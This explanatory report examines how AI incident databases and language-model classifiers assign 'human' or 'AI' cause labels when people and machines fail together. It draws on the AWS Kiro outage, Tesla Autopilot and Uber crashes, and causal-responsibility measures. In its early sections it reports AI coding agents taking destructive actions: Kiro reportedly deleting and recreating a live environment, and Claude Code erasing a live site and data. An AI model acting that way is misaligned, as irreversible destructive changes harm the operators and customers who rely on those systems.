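# How automated classifiers assign cause and blame when people and AI systems fail together

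## From incident report to cause label

AI incident databases are public collections of events in which an AI system contributed to harm, drawn mostly from news reports. Some of them give each record a cause label, such as "human" or "AI", that says who or what caused the incident. Language models now write many of these labels, and researchers and journalists count them and cite the totals as evidence about risk. The labels are hardest to assign in a joint failure, where both a person's act or omission and a machine's behaviour or limits contributed to the harm. For example, several parties labelled the cause of an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, and their labels conflict.

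### The Kiro outage

Kiro is Amazon's AI coding agent, which can write code and make changes to running systems. In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, went down in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times first reported the story on 19 February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to its account, as retold in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Kiro was running with its operator's permissions, and the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such a change would normally require.

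Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that the involvement of AI tools was a "coincidence" (quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*).

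Two databases then recorded the event. The AI Incident Database (AIID) groups press and other reports by incident. The description in its *Incident 1442* (2026) qualifies nearly every claim with "reportedly" or "allegedly". The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses language models to find and label incidents in the news. The machine-written text of its entry, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool*, is much less cautious and classifies the outage as an AI incident "due to the AI system's malfunction directly causing operational harm".

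| | Financial Times, via The Decoder | Amazon | AI Incident Database, description | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 hours | "brief" | about 13 hours | 13 hours |
| Deletion | Kiro chose it | no mention | Kiro "reportedly" did it | no mention, only "unauthorized changes" |
| Engineers' part | let Kiro act, with no second approval | a misconfigured access role | "allegedly" let Kiro act | none, apart from Amazon's claim of user error |
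| Cause named | Kiro's action | user error | none | malfunction of the AI system |

The parties agree on more than the bottom row suggests. Nobody disputes that the service failed, that Kiro was in use at the time (even if by coincidence), or that the access was wider than it should have been. They do dispute how serious the outage was and whether it was the only one. The Financial Times reported a second outage, which Amazon at first said did not affect a "customer facing AWS service"; its published statement called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The deletion would be the strongest evidence for an "AI" label, but Amazon neither confirmed nor denied it, as TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out.

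Even if the Financial Times account is right in every detail, the label is still open. A but-for cause is a factor without which the harm would not have happened, and at least two factors qualify here. Kiro could not have deleted the environment with narrower permissions, and it would not have done so, whatever its permissions, if its plan had been less drastic. The lack of mandatory peer review may be another cause, since Amazon began requiring it for access to production (the live systems that customers use) after the outage. That gap was a matter of company procedure more than of one engineer's slip. Two people could therefore agree on every event in the chain and still choose different labels, "user error" or "AI", because they differ only over which true statement to record as the cause.

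Amazon leaves the AI out because, it argues, any tool or person could have done the same. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* replies that a person could have done it but didn't. That seems right about this outage, since something can be a cause even if something else could have had the same effect. Amazon's argument works better as a claim about risk in general. If engineers in the same role wiped environments just as often by hand, we could learn little about the danger of agents from one outage with Kiro. The reporter in The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) guesses that they would not, since few engineers would scrap and rebuild something just to make a change. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Neither side gave any rates, so the question remains open.

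The OECD label has a different weakness, which is that it is stronger than the definition required. Under the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an event can count as an AI incident if the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to harm "directly or indirectly". "Use" and "indirectly" would have been enough to include this event. The model wrote "malfunction" and "directly", although nobody had established either. It also wrote "unauthorized changes", although the Financial Times reported that engineers had allowed Kiro to make them. A charitable reader could take "unauthorized" to mean that nobody approved the deletion itself, but a reader who sees only the OECD entry will probably think the agent exceeded its permissions.

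### Cause, responsibility, blame and liability

"User error" looks like a finding about cause, but most people will also read it as blame. Cause labels are difficult partly because everyday words for failure combine several judgements, and one of these can be right when another is wrong.

Cause is a matter of what made a difference to the outcome. An engineer can be a cause, and so can an agent, an access role or an out-of-date web page. Responsibility has to do with duties: whose job it was to set the permissions, or to keep the service running. People and organisations hold such duties before anything goes wrong, and Amazon is responsible for Cost Explorer however the argument about Kiro comes out. Blame needs something further, namely that someone fell short of what others could reasonably expect and had no good excuse. An engineer who did not know the role was too broad and one who knew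 and carried on anyway would have played the same causal part in the outage, but the first deserves a good deal less blame. (Amazon does not identify the "user" in "user error". It could be the engineer who started Kiro or whoever configured the role, and these may be different people.)

Legal liability is an obligation that the law imposes, often to pay compensation. Many legal systems hold a manufacturer liable for a defective product without proof that anyone was careless, but carelessness that harms nobody usually creates no duty to compensate. Amazon reports that it received no customer inquiries about the Cost Explorer interruption, which is relevant to liability but hardly to cause.

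A second dispute at Amazon involves the same mixture of cause and fault. After outages on its shopping site in March 2026, Amazon stated that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". In the same post, it said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If "cause" means but-for cause, and the engineer would not have made the change without the advice, the two statements are hard to reconcile. They fit together much better if "cause" means something closer to fault, in the sense that the engineer should have checked the advice and Amazon's systems should have contained the mistake.

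"Malfunction" has a similar problem, because it implies that a machine did not work as designed. In the Financial Times account, Kiro made a bad plan and carried it out competently, with permissions that allowed every step. Whether that is a malfunction depends on what Kiro's designers meant it to do, which none of the accounts of the outage describes.

Databases do not always distinguish responsibility from cause either. The AIID carries labels from a taxonomy developed at MIT, a fixed set of defined categories from which a coder chooses. The introduction to the AI Incident Database's page on the taxonomy, *MIT*, refers to "the entity responsible for the risk", but the definition below it refers to the entity "presented as the main cause of the risk". A careful coder might exclude Kiro under the first phrase, because software has no duties, but could include it under the second.

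### Why people stop checking

Experiments on automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less closely when it usually works, suggest that people often can't be relied on to keep checking. Anyone who writes "the engineer should have checked" is assuming that they can.

The classic result comes from *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh. Volunteers at a simplified flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. They also had to catch any fault the automation missed. They caught about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when its reliability kept switching between high and low. In a further experiment, monitoring the gauges was the only task, and volunteers did it well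 even with constant reliability. So when they had other tasks, they seem to have moved their attention to the work that needed it, which is sensible while the automation works but leaves them more likely to miss its failures.

Reviewing an agent's code differs from watching gauges, and the evidence that the effect carries over is mostly anecdotal. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an unnamed Amazon engineer who describes colleagues so reliant on AI that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". The coder, Alexey Grigorev, was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when it erased the live site and years of course data. Because of a small setup mistake on his new laptop, the automation misidentified what was safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support. The incident was another joint failure, and he took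 the blame for it, writing that he had "over-relied" on the agent and, by letting it carry out changes from start to finish, had removed the checks that should have stopped it.

SonarSource, which sells code-scanning software and so has an interest in the result, surveyed 1,100 developers. TechTarget reports that 96% of them did not trust AI code to be functionally correct, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. If those figures are roughly right, complacency is not simply misplaced trust, because some developers doubt the code and still don't always check it. An analyst quoted by TechTarget blames pressure to deliver faster, and Engadget reports that Amazon's managers had set a goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro.

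A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that in the outages the engineers "let the AI agent resolve an issue without intervention". That sounds more like a decision not to monitor than a lapse in monitoring, and nobody has reported that an engineer was watching Kiro and missed the deletion. Either way, a "human" label would leave out part of the explanation. People tend to stop checking machines that perform consistently, especially when they have other work to do, and whoever designs the machine or sets the approval rules can anticipate this.

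### From the event to a percentage

A classifier is any automated procedure that assigns labels to incident reports, here usually a language model with written instructions. It works only from what people wrote about the event, and the description of the cause can change considerably before it reaches the classifier.

Information about an incident's causes can be lost inside the company before a classifier sees it. Amazon wrote an internal postmortem of the Kiro outage, but press accounts of the outage rely on anonymous employees and the company's replies. In the shopping-site case, the Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for an internal meeting. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the first version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The deletion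 may have been an honest correction, as Amazon maintains that only one incident involved AI tools, or an attempt to make the account look better. A classifier given only the later version could not consider that factor.

News outlets then retell each other's stories, and details change. Gizmodo attributes the second AWS incident to Kiro as well, while The Decoder and The Verge attribute it to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. The AIID record of the Kiro outage holds five reports: three news articles based on the Financial Times story, Amazon's rebuttal, and a blog post titled "How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer". It doesn't include the original Financial Times article. Four of the five headlines attribute the outage to the AI, but at least three of those four reports are based on a single investigation, so a model that treated them as independent sources would count the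 same evidence several times.

The classifier then picks from the available categories. In the MIT taxonomy, the field for cause, "Entity", has the values "AI", "Human" and "Other", with no separate value for a joint failure. The classifier labeled the Kiro outage "AI". That label appears without a hedge on the same AIID page as the description full of "reportedly" and "allegedly".

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) gives two reasons why databases use language models for this work. Simon Mylius built the tool behind the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to classify the incidents in the AIID. His first reason is volume. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) drew on a little over 750 incidents; the tracker now covers 1,600, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*.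 At the OECD, the models behind AIM sift about 1,000 AI-related news events a day. Mylius's second reason is relabelling. When someone devises a new taxonomy, a model can apply it to every old record, whereas people would have to reread the whole archive. The OECD is doing this with records it collected before November 2024. The AIID already has three taxonomies, according to its *List of taxonomies*, and each is the responsibility of whoever contributed it.

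Once incidents are labelled, the labels can be counted to show totals and trends. The AIID's page for the MIT taxonomy lists 699 incidents under "AI", 281 under "Human" and 8 under "Other", so about 71% are labelled as caused by AI. A later section discusses how far such totals skew. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* page, the share of incidents attributed to humans rather than AI has risen every year since 2021.

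The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) lists the 2026 World Disasters Report and *Time* magazine among the publications that have used the tracker's output. *Time* passed on a warning about the "noise" in media reports. Mylius himself wrote in 2025 that the tool still misclassified some incidents and that readers should treat its trends as "illustrative" until further validation.

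## Deciding what the label should claim

A driver-assistance system can steer and brake a car, but a person has to supervise it. Suppose one is driving towards a stopped truck. The driver is looking at a phone and doesn't brake. The system fails to recognise the truck and doesn't brake either. If either had braked, the car would have stopped in time. A coder whose taxonomy offers only "human" and "AI" has to pick one. As with the Kiro outage, agreeing on the facts doesn't settle the choice, so the coder first has to decide what the label claims.

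### Three ways to count two failures

To apply the but-for test, the coder changes one factor, leaves everything else as it was, and asks whether the harm would still have happened. If the driver had braked, there would have been no crash, so the driver's failure is a but-for cause. The system's failure is also a but-for cause, for the same reason. The test sets no limit on the number of but-for causes, and most events have many.

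The but-for test gives an odd result when more than one failure is enough to cause the harm by itself. Suppose the car is now going so fast that it will miss the truck only if the system slows it early and the driver then steers around the truck. The system doesn't slow the car, and the driver doesn't steer. If only the driver had acted correctly, the car would still have been going too fast, and if only the system had, nobody would have steered. Neither failure is therefore a but-for cause of the crash, and a coder who relied on the test alone would have to clear both the driver and the system.

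The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid this result by letting the coder change other things first. On their definition, a factor is a cause if the outcome would depend on it in some altered version of the situation. The alteration must not prevent the outcome by itself, or the coder could turn almost anything into a cause. They then define a degree of responsibility:

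degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

A factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the factor decisive. Anything that isn't a cause has a degree of 0. For example, if a candidate wins an election 6–5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

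In the crash where either party could have stopped the car, k is 0 for both failures, so each gets a degree of 1. In the faster crash, the driver's failure to steer becomes decisive only if the coder supposes one other change, that the system slowed the car. So k is 1 and the driver's degree is 1/2. The same reasoning gives the system 1/2.

These degrees aren't shares, because they don't always add up to 1. They total 2 in the slower crash, 1 in the faster one, and 11/6 for the eleven voters. Anyone who wants shares can use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 to divide the gains from a joint effort. For a crash, the coder adds the failures one at a time, credits each with the difference it makes when it is added, and averages that credit over every possible order. In the slower crash, one failure alone does nothing, so whichever comes second gets all the credit. Each failure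 comes second in one of the two possible orders, so each averages 1/2. In the faster crash, whichever comes first gets all the credit, and the average is again 1/2.

| | Crash needs both failures | Either failure is enough |
|---|---|---|
| But-for causes | driver and system | neither |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| One-answer label | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

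The Shapley value is the same for both crashes, even though fixing either the driver's habits or the system's vision would be enough to prevent the slower crash, while preventing the faster one requires fixing both. The degree of responsibility reflects that difference. Shapley values are better for totals, because each incident adds exactly 1 to the count.

The shares also depend on how finely the coder divides the failures. Suppose the coder splits the system's part of the slower crash into "did not warn" and "did not brake", and either a warning or braking would have prevented the crash. Each of the three failures now gets 1/3, so the system's total rises from 1/2 to 2/3 without any change in what happened, while the degrees of responsibility all stay at 1.

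The table doesn't support a label of 1 and 0 in either column. Averaging over many incidents won't fix the problem. Across a hundred crashes like the slower one, a coder who always picks the driver will report 100% human error and one who always picks the system will report 100% AI failure, without either making a factual mistake.

Timing can change the answer too. In an example Chockler and Halpern use, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, so Suzy's throw isn't a but-for cause. If the coder's model includes only the two throws and the broken bottle, both throws count as causes. If the model also includes whose rock hit, Suzy's throw is a cause with a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and Billy's has a degree of 0. The same problem could arise if an AI agent deleted a database a second before an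 engineer's faulty script would have deleted it. If a news report mentioned both errors but gave no timeline, even a careful coder would get the wrong answer.

### How far back to go

The stopping rule, which sets how far back along a chain of causes the coder goes, can reverse a label even when everyone counts in the same way. Suppose the driver in the slower crash was looking at the phone because the system had driven well for an hour and rarely checked that anyone was watching. A coder who stops at the last omission before impact assigns the cause to the inattentive driver. A coder who goes back one more step finds weak driver monitoring and assigns the cause to the machine. Another step back, the coder reaches the person at the manufacturer who chose that monitoring, and assigns the cause to a human again, but not to the driver.

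The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and states their probable cause, has found this chain in real crashes. Its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists findings that recur across its investigations of partly automated cars. Drivers can disengage from the task for long periods, and the usual method of keeping them engaged, sensing their hands on the steering wheel, is inadequate. The board also found that driver monitoring had no performance standards, which extends the chain back to the regulator.

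Each earlier cause in the chain needs its own evidence. Weak driver monitoring is a but-for cause of the crash only if better monitoring would have made the driver look back at the road. Many people also look at their phones in cars with no automation.

I don't think any stopping point is the natural one, but some rules are lopsided.

Suppose a coder traces the driver's inattention back to the system's weak monitoring, but doesn't trace the system's failure to detect a truck back to the driver's decision to use it on an unsuitable road. That coder will name the machine more often, whatever the evidence. A coder with the opposite habit will name the driver more often. Letting coders trace causes back without limit doesn't help either, because people designed every machine, so the chain would always end at "human".

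### What counts as abnormal

People rarely treat all but-for causes as equal. The stopped truck is also a but-for cause, but a coder would ignore it if it was waiting at a red light and might not if someone had abandoned it there. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of cause that accounts for what is normal or typical, because both affect what people call a cause. People tend to pick the abnormal factor as "the" cause, and a later section examines experiments on this tendency.

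When a person and an AI system fail together, treating whatever was abnormal as the cause only moves the disagreement to what counts as normal. A driver who looks at a phone is abnormal compared with an ideal driver, but much less so compared with other people who have spent an hour with a machine that works. A system that misses a stopped truck is abnormal if drivers can expect it to brake for anything ahead, but quite normal if the manual warns that it often won't.

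Some measures of causation include a norm of expected behavior. In *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) score how much one road user's movement reduces another's collision-free options, compared with the movement that others would expect. If a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path and leaves half the options that the expected movement would have left, it scores about 0.5. A robot that does exactly what others expect scores 0 by definition, however few options the pedestrian has. The choice of expected movement therefore determines much of the score.

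Blame also depends on what a person believed before acting. Chockler and Halpern define degree of blame as the degree of responsibility the person should have expected to bear, given those beliefs. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

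Under this definition, a driver in the slower crash who is 90% sure that the system will brake has a degree of blame of only 0.1 for looking away, because looking away matters only in the remaining 10% of cases. The definition therefore assigns less blame to drivers who trust the system more, even if their trust is foolish. Chockler and Halpern partly anticipate this problem, noting that in legal arguments what someone should have known may matter more than what they did know.

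### Four Autopilot crashes

The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent future ones and does not assign fault or blame. Its statement of probable cause can have several parts and often adds contributing factors. Between 2017 and 2020, it published findings on four crashes in which drivers were using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system.

| Crash | Probable cause | Contributing |
|---|---|---|
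| Williston, Florida, 2016: car hit a truck crossing its path | Truck driver failed to yield; car driver was inattentive because he relied too much on the automation | Autopilot's design, which let him disengage for long periods and use it in ways Tesla warned against |
| Culver City, California, 2018: car hit a stationary fire truck | Driver's inattention and overreliance; Autopilot's design, which let him disengage; his use of it against Tesla's guidance | None |
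| Mountain View, California, 2018: car hit a highway barrier | Autopilot steered out of the lane because of its limitations; driver did not respond, owing to distraction and overreliance | Ineffective monitoring of the driver's engagement |
| Delray Beach, Florida, 2019: car hit a truck crossing its path | Truck driver failed to yield; car driver was inattentive because he relied too much on the automation | Autopilot's design; Tesla's failure to limit where drivers could use it; the federal road-safety regulator's failure to develop a way of checking such limits |

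All four findings include both the Tesla driver's overreliance on Autopilot and a shortcoming of the system. But a database that kept only the first factor in each probable cause would record three crashes as "human" and one as "AI". Two of the three "human" labels would refer to truck drivers who were not using Autopilot.

Keeping the whole probable cause but dropping the contributing factors would not be much better. A design that let the driver disengage is part of the probable cause at Culver City but only a contributing factor at Williston and Delray Beach. Some of the difference may come from the truck drivers' errors in those two crashes, which gave the board another prominent cause to name. Even so, a coder can't safely use "probable" and "contributing" to measure how much a factor mattered.

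The board wants to prevent future crashes, which helps to explain why its findings trace the causes of a crash back to anyone who could help. After Williston, it recommended that manufacturers stop drivers from using partial automation in conditions it was not designed for, and that they find an effective way to monitor drivers' engagement. It has also made recommendations to federal agencies.

### Benavides v. Tesla

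A civil court has to decide who pays and how much. In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, when it ran through an intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla.

The two sides agreed on much of what happened, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). McGee had switched on Autopilot and then pressed the accelerator, which raised the car's speed from a restricted 45 mph to 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not warn him about them or apply its emergency brakes. Both sides accepted that an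 attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

They also agreed on some facts about the months before. McGee had owned the car for three months and had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often got Autopilot back by pulling over, shifting into Park and returning to Drive. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access. It also let drivers use Autopilot on that road, although according to the manual the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads.

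McGee's inattention was therefore a but-for cause by any account. It was harder to say whether Tesla's design was one too. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had geofencing, which would have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads; a camera to check that the driver was paying attention; and automatic braking for obstacles outside its lane. Their experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot. This weakens the case for geofencing and perhaps for the camera, but not for braking, which would have worked regardless of why he looked down. However, one of the experts had never firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have triggered.

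Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that the judge largely rejected Tesla's theory that the driver alone was to blame and left the matter to a jury. In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* puts Tesla's share of the compensation at roughly $43 million out of $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

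These percentages are hard to derive from any causal measure, though they look like causal shares. If the plaintiffs were right that each of the three missing features would have prevented the crash, there would be four but-for causes, each with degree of responsibility 1. The Shapley value would then give McGee 1/4 and Tesla 3/4, or half each if the coder treated Tesla's design as a single factor. The jury was dividing fault, which depends on how badly each party behaved as well as on what difference the behaviour made.

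Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee was the "sole but-for and proximate cause". A proximate cause is one the law treats as closely enough connected to the harm to justify liability. The company pointed out that McGee had his hands on the wheel and his foot on the accelerator, and that he knew the stop sign from driving the road every week. It said the claim that geofencing or a camera would have changed his behaviour was speculation, and argued that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. As a fallback, it wanted McGee's share to be "much closer to 100% than 67%".

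McGee's admitted carelessness doesn't justify the word "sole", because a crash can have more than one but-for cause. Tesla's best argument is that the missing features would have made no difference. If that is true of all three, the design was not a cause. What other cars could do in 2019 bears on whether it was reasonable to expect Tesla's car to brake for the Tahoe. That is a question about norms, and Florida law does tell juries to consider the state of the art when the product was made. It doesn't bear on causation, because a car that braked for the Tahoe would have prevented the crash whether or not anyone sold such a car at the time.

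Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. In July, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. Business groups also backed Tesla. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) describes the crash as "caused by a reckless driver's own misuse of his vehicle". The Chamber's case page lists the appeal as pending (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

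People have already reduced the jury's two numbers to one. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a lawyer for the Washington Legal Foundation, which supports Tesla's appeal, says the jury found the driver "primarily responsible". That fairly describes the driver's 67% share but omits the other third. Electrek's headline mentions only Tesla and Autopilot. A classifier could reasonably label the crash "human" from the foundation's page and "AI" from the headline, although both describe the same verdict.

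### When one answer is enough

Much of the apparent conflict between these answers arises because they address different questions. A coder who wants to know what would have prevented the harm needs the but-for test, and one who also wants to know how much else would have had to change needs the degree of responsibility. Shapley values divide each harm so that the totals add up. The NTSB looks for what should change before the next crash, and the jury had to decide how much of the loss Tesla should bear and whether it deserved punishment. A reader can't tell from a bare label of "human" or "AI" which of these questions the coder had in mind.

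A label that names a single cause is defensible when only one candidate made a difference. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports on a Model 3 that crashed into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. "Human" is a fair label if pressing the accelerator that far would have caused the same crash in a car without Autopilot, and nothing about Autopilot led the driver to do it. McGee's case differs because he never pressed the pedal more than 20% of the way down, and Autopilot stayed at least partly engaged. Even in the Texas crash, a coder whose stopping rule traces causes further back might ask why the car accepted full acceleration towards a house.

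A single answer can also be right when the question is narrow enough to have only one, such as who had the last good chance to prevent the harm. In the Benavides case that was McGee, since by the court's account he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the final five seconds. But totals of such answers would be weak evidence of whether people or machines are the greater danger. Driver-assistance systems require a person to be ready to take over at any moment, so the person will nearly always have had the last chance, however badly the machine performed.

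## Choosing a causal framework from accident analysis

Asking who had the last chance to prevent a harm leaves out most of the causes that led to it. Accident investigators record the rest using frameworks, which are sets of categories or types of diagram for deciding which factors to look for and how to connect them. Anyone who labels AI incidents can use one too, but the frameworks classify the same facts differently, and some make a machine's failure hard to record. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a good case for comparing them, because the car recorded the last seconds before the crash in detail and researchers later analysed it with eight methods.

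### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo with an experimental Uber system that did all the driving on a fixed route. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and while the car was moving she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put it.

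| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle"; predicts that she will stay out of the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; registers an emergency but holds off braking | Looks up a moment later |
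| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Takes the steering wheel |

Whenever the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Once the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently, and relied on the operator to intervene. But the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. By the time the delay ended, the system could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limit, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

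Volvo's own emergency braking did not intervene either. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.

The crash looks like a joint failure in which either the person or the machine could have prevented the harm. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, and its braking system prevented the crash in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Uber simulated the crash with software from six months later, which recognised her 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. Both companies had an interest in these results, and Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors. Still, if the results are roughly right, the operator's inattention and the machine's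 limits were both but-for causes.

Uber's decisions mattered too. About five months before the crash, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. This operator had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving.

The board named the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

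That statement omits the software's failure to recognise a pedestrian. The failure appears among the report's 19 findings, as part of a risk that Uber "did not adequately manage". The board reasoned that an experimental system is bound to have limits, so the danger depends on the safeguards around it. That judgement about what counts as normal is sensible for preventing the next crash, but a coder who used the whole statement, including the contributing factors, would find only people and organisations and would have to write "human". The board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote separately that "automation played a significant part".

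### Swiss cheese and HFACS

In 1990, the psychologist James Reason proposed what people now call the Swiss cheese model. It represents an organisation's defences as slices of cheese, and an accident happens when the holes in the slices line up. Some holes are active failures, the unsafe acts of the people closest to the accident. Others are latent failures, such as poor training or a bad staffing decision, which can go unnoticed for months. In Tempe, the operator's glance at her phone was an active failure, and the lack of a second person in the car was a latent one.

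The Swiss cheese model doesn't specify what an investigator should look for. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, complained that it "never defines what the 'holes in the cheese' really are". They listed the holes in their own system, HFACS, which they first developed from more than 300 naval aviation accidents. HFACS has since become one of the most widely used frameworks for transport accidents, according to *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) Applications in Transportation Human Factors* (Lv, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

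HFACS sorts failures into four levels. The lowest covers unsafe acts, which are either errors (unintended actions or honest misjudgements) or violations (deliberate breaches of the rules). The higher levels are, in ascending order, preconditions for unsafe acts, such as fatigue or bad weather; unsafe supervision; and organisational influences, such as budget cuts.

The US armed forces use their own version. Under the Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022), investigators establish everything that contributed to the accident, work out how those factors influenced one another, assign a code to each, and write a statement of the evidence for every code.

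*Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2019) applied HFACS and seven other methods to the Tempe crash. They worked from a short preliminary report and news coverage, before the NTSB had finished its investigation. Their HFACS analysis has 12 entries.

| HFACS level | Entries for Tempe |
|---|---|
| Organisational influences | Uber failed to identify risky behaviour in the testing programme |
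| Unsafe supervision | Driver had too many tasks; plans for the programme failed to identify drivers' risky behaviour |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Paved area looked like a crossing; signs were unlit; Uber had disabled Volvo's braking; software misclassified the obstacle; pedestrian was intoxicated; driver's tasks conflicted |
| Unsafe acts | Pedestrian did not use the crossing; driver lost awareness of the road; driver allegedly watched a show on her phone |

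The operator's inattention is classified as two unsafe acts at the bottom level. The software's misclassification is one level up, in the same group as the unlit signs.

Even the operator's phone use can be coded in more than one way. Stanton and colleagues coded it as a "routine" violation, which in HFACS is a habitual breach that those in charge often tolerate. There is some support for this, since Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones in the eleven months to February 2018, so the habit was not hers alone. But Uber fired nine of them and retrained the other nine, which does not fit the tolerance part of that definition well. The military version of HFACS also has a code for "extreme lack of discipline", meaning that someone knew the rule and broke it for no good reason. A coder who chose that code would have much less reason to look at Uber's supervisors. The NTSB instead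 described the distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

### Where HFACS puts the machine

Critics can argue that HFACS is biased towards attributing a joint failure to the person, because it starts from what the person did. Investigators using the military version first ask what the individual "did or failed to do" that allowed the accident to happen. They then use a checklist of human causes to consider whether the person's physical and mental condition, the surroundings, training, supervision, communication, resources or written standards affected someone's performance.

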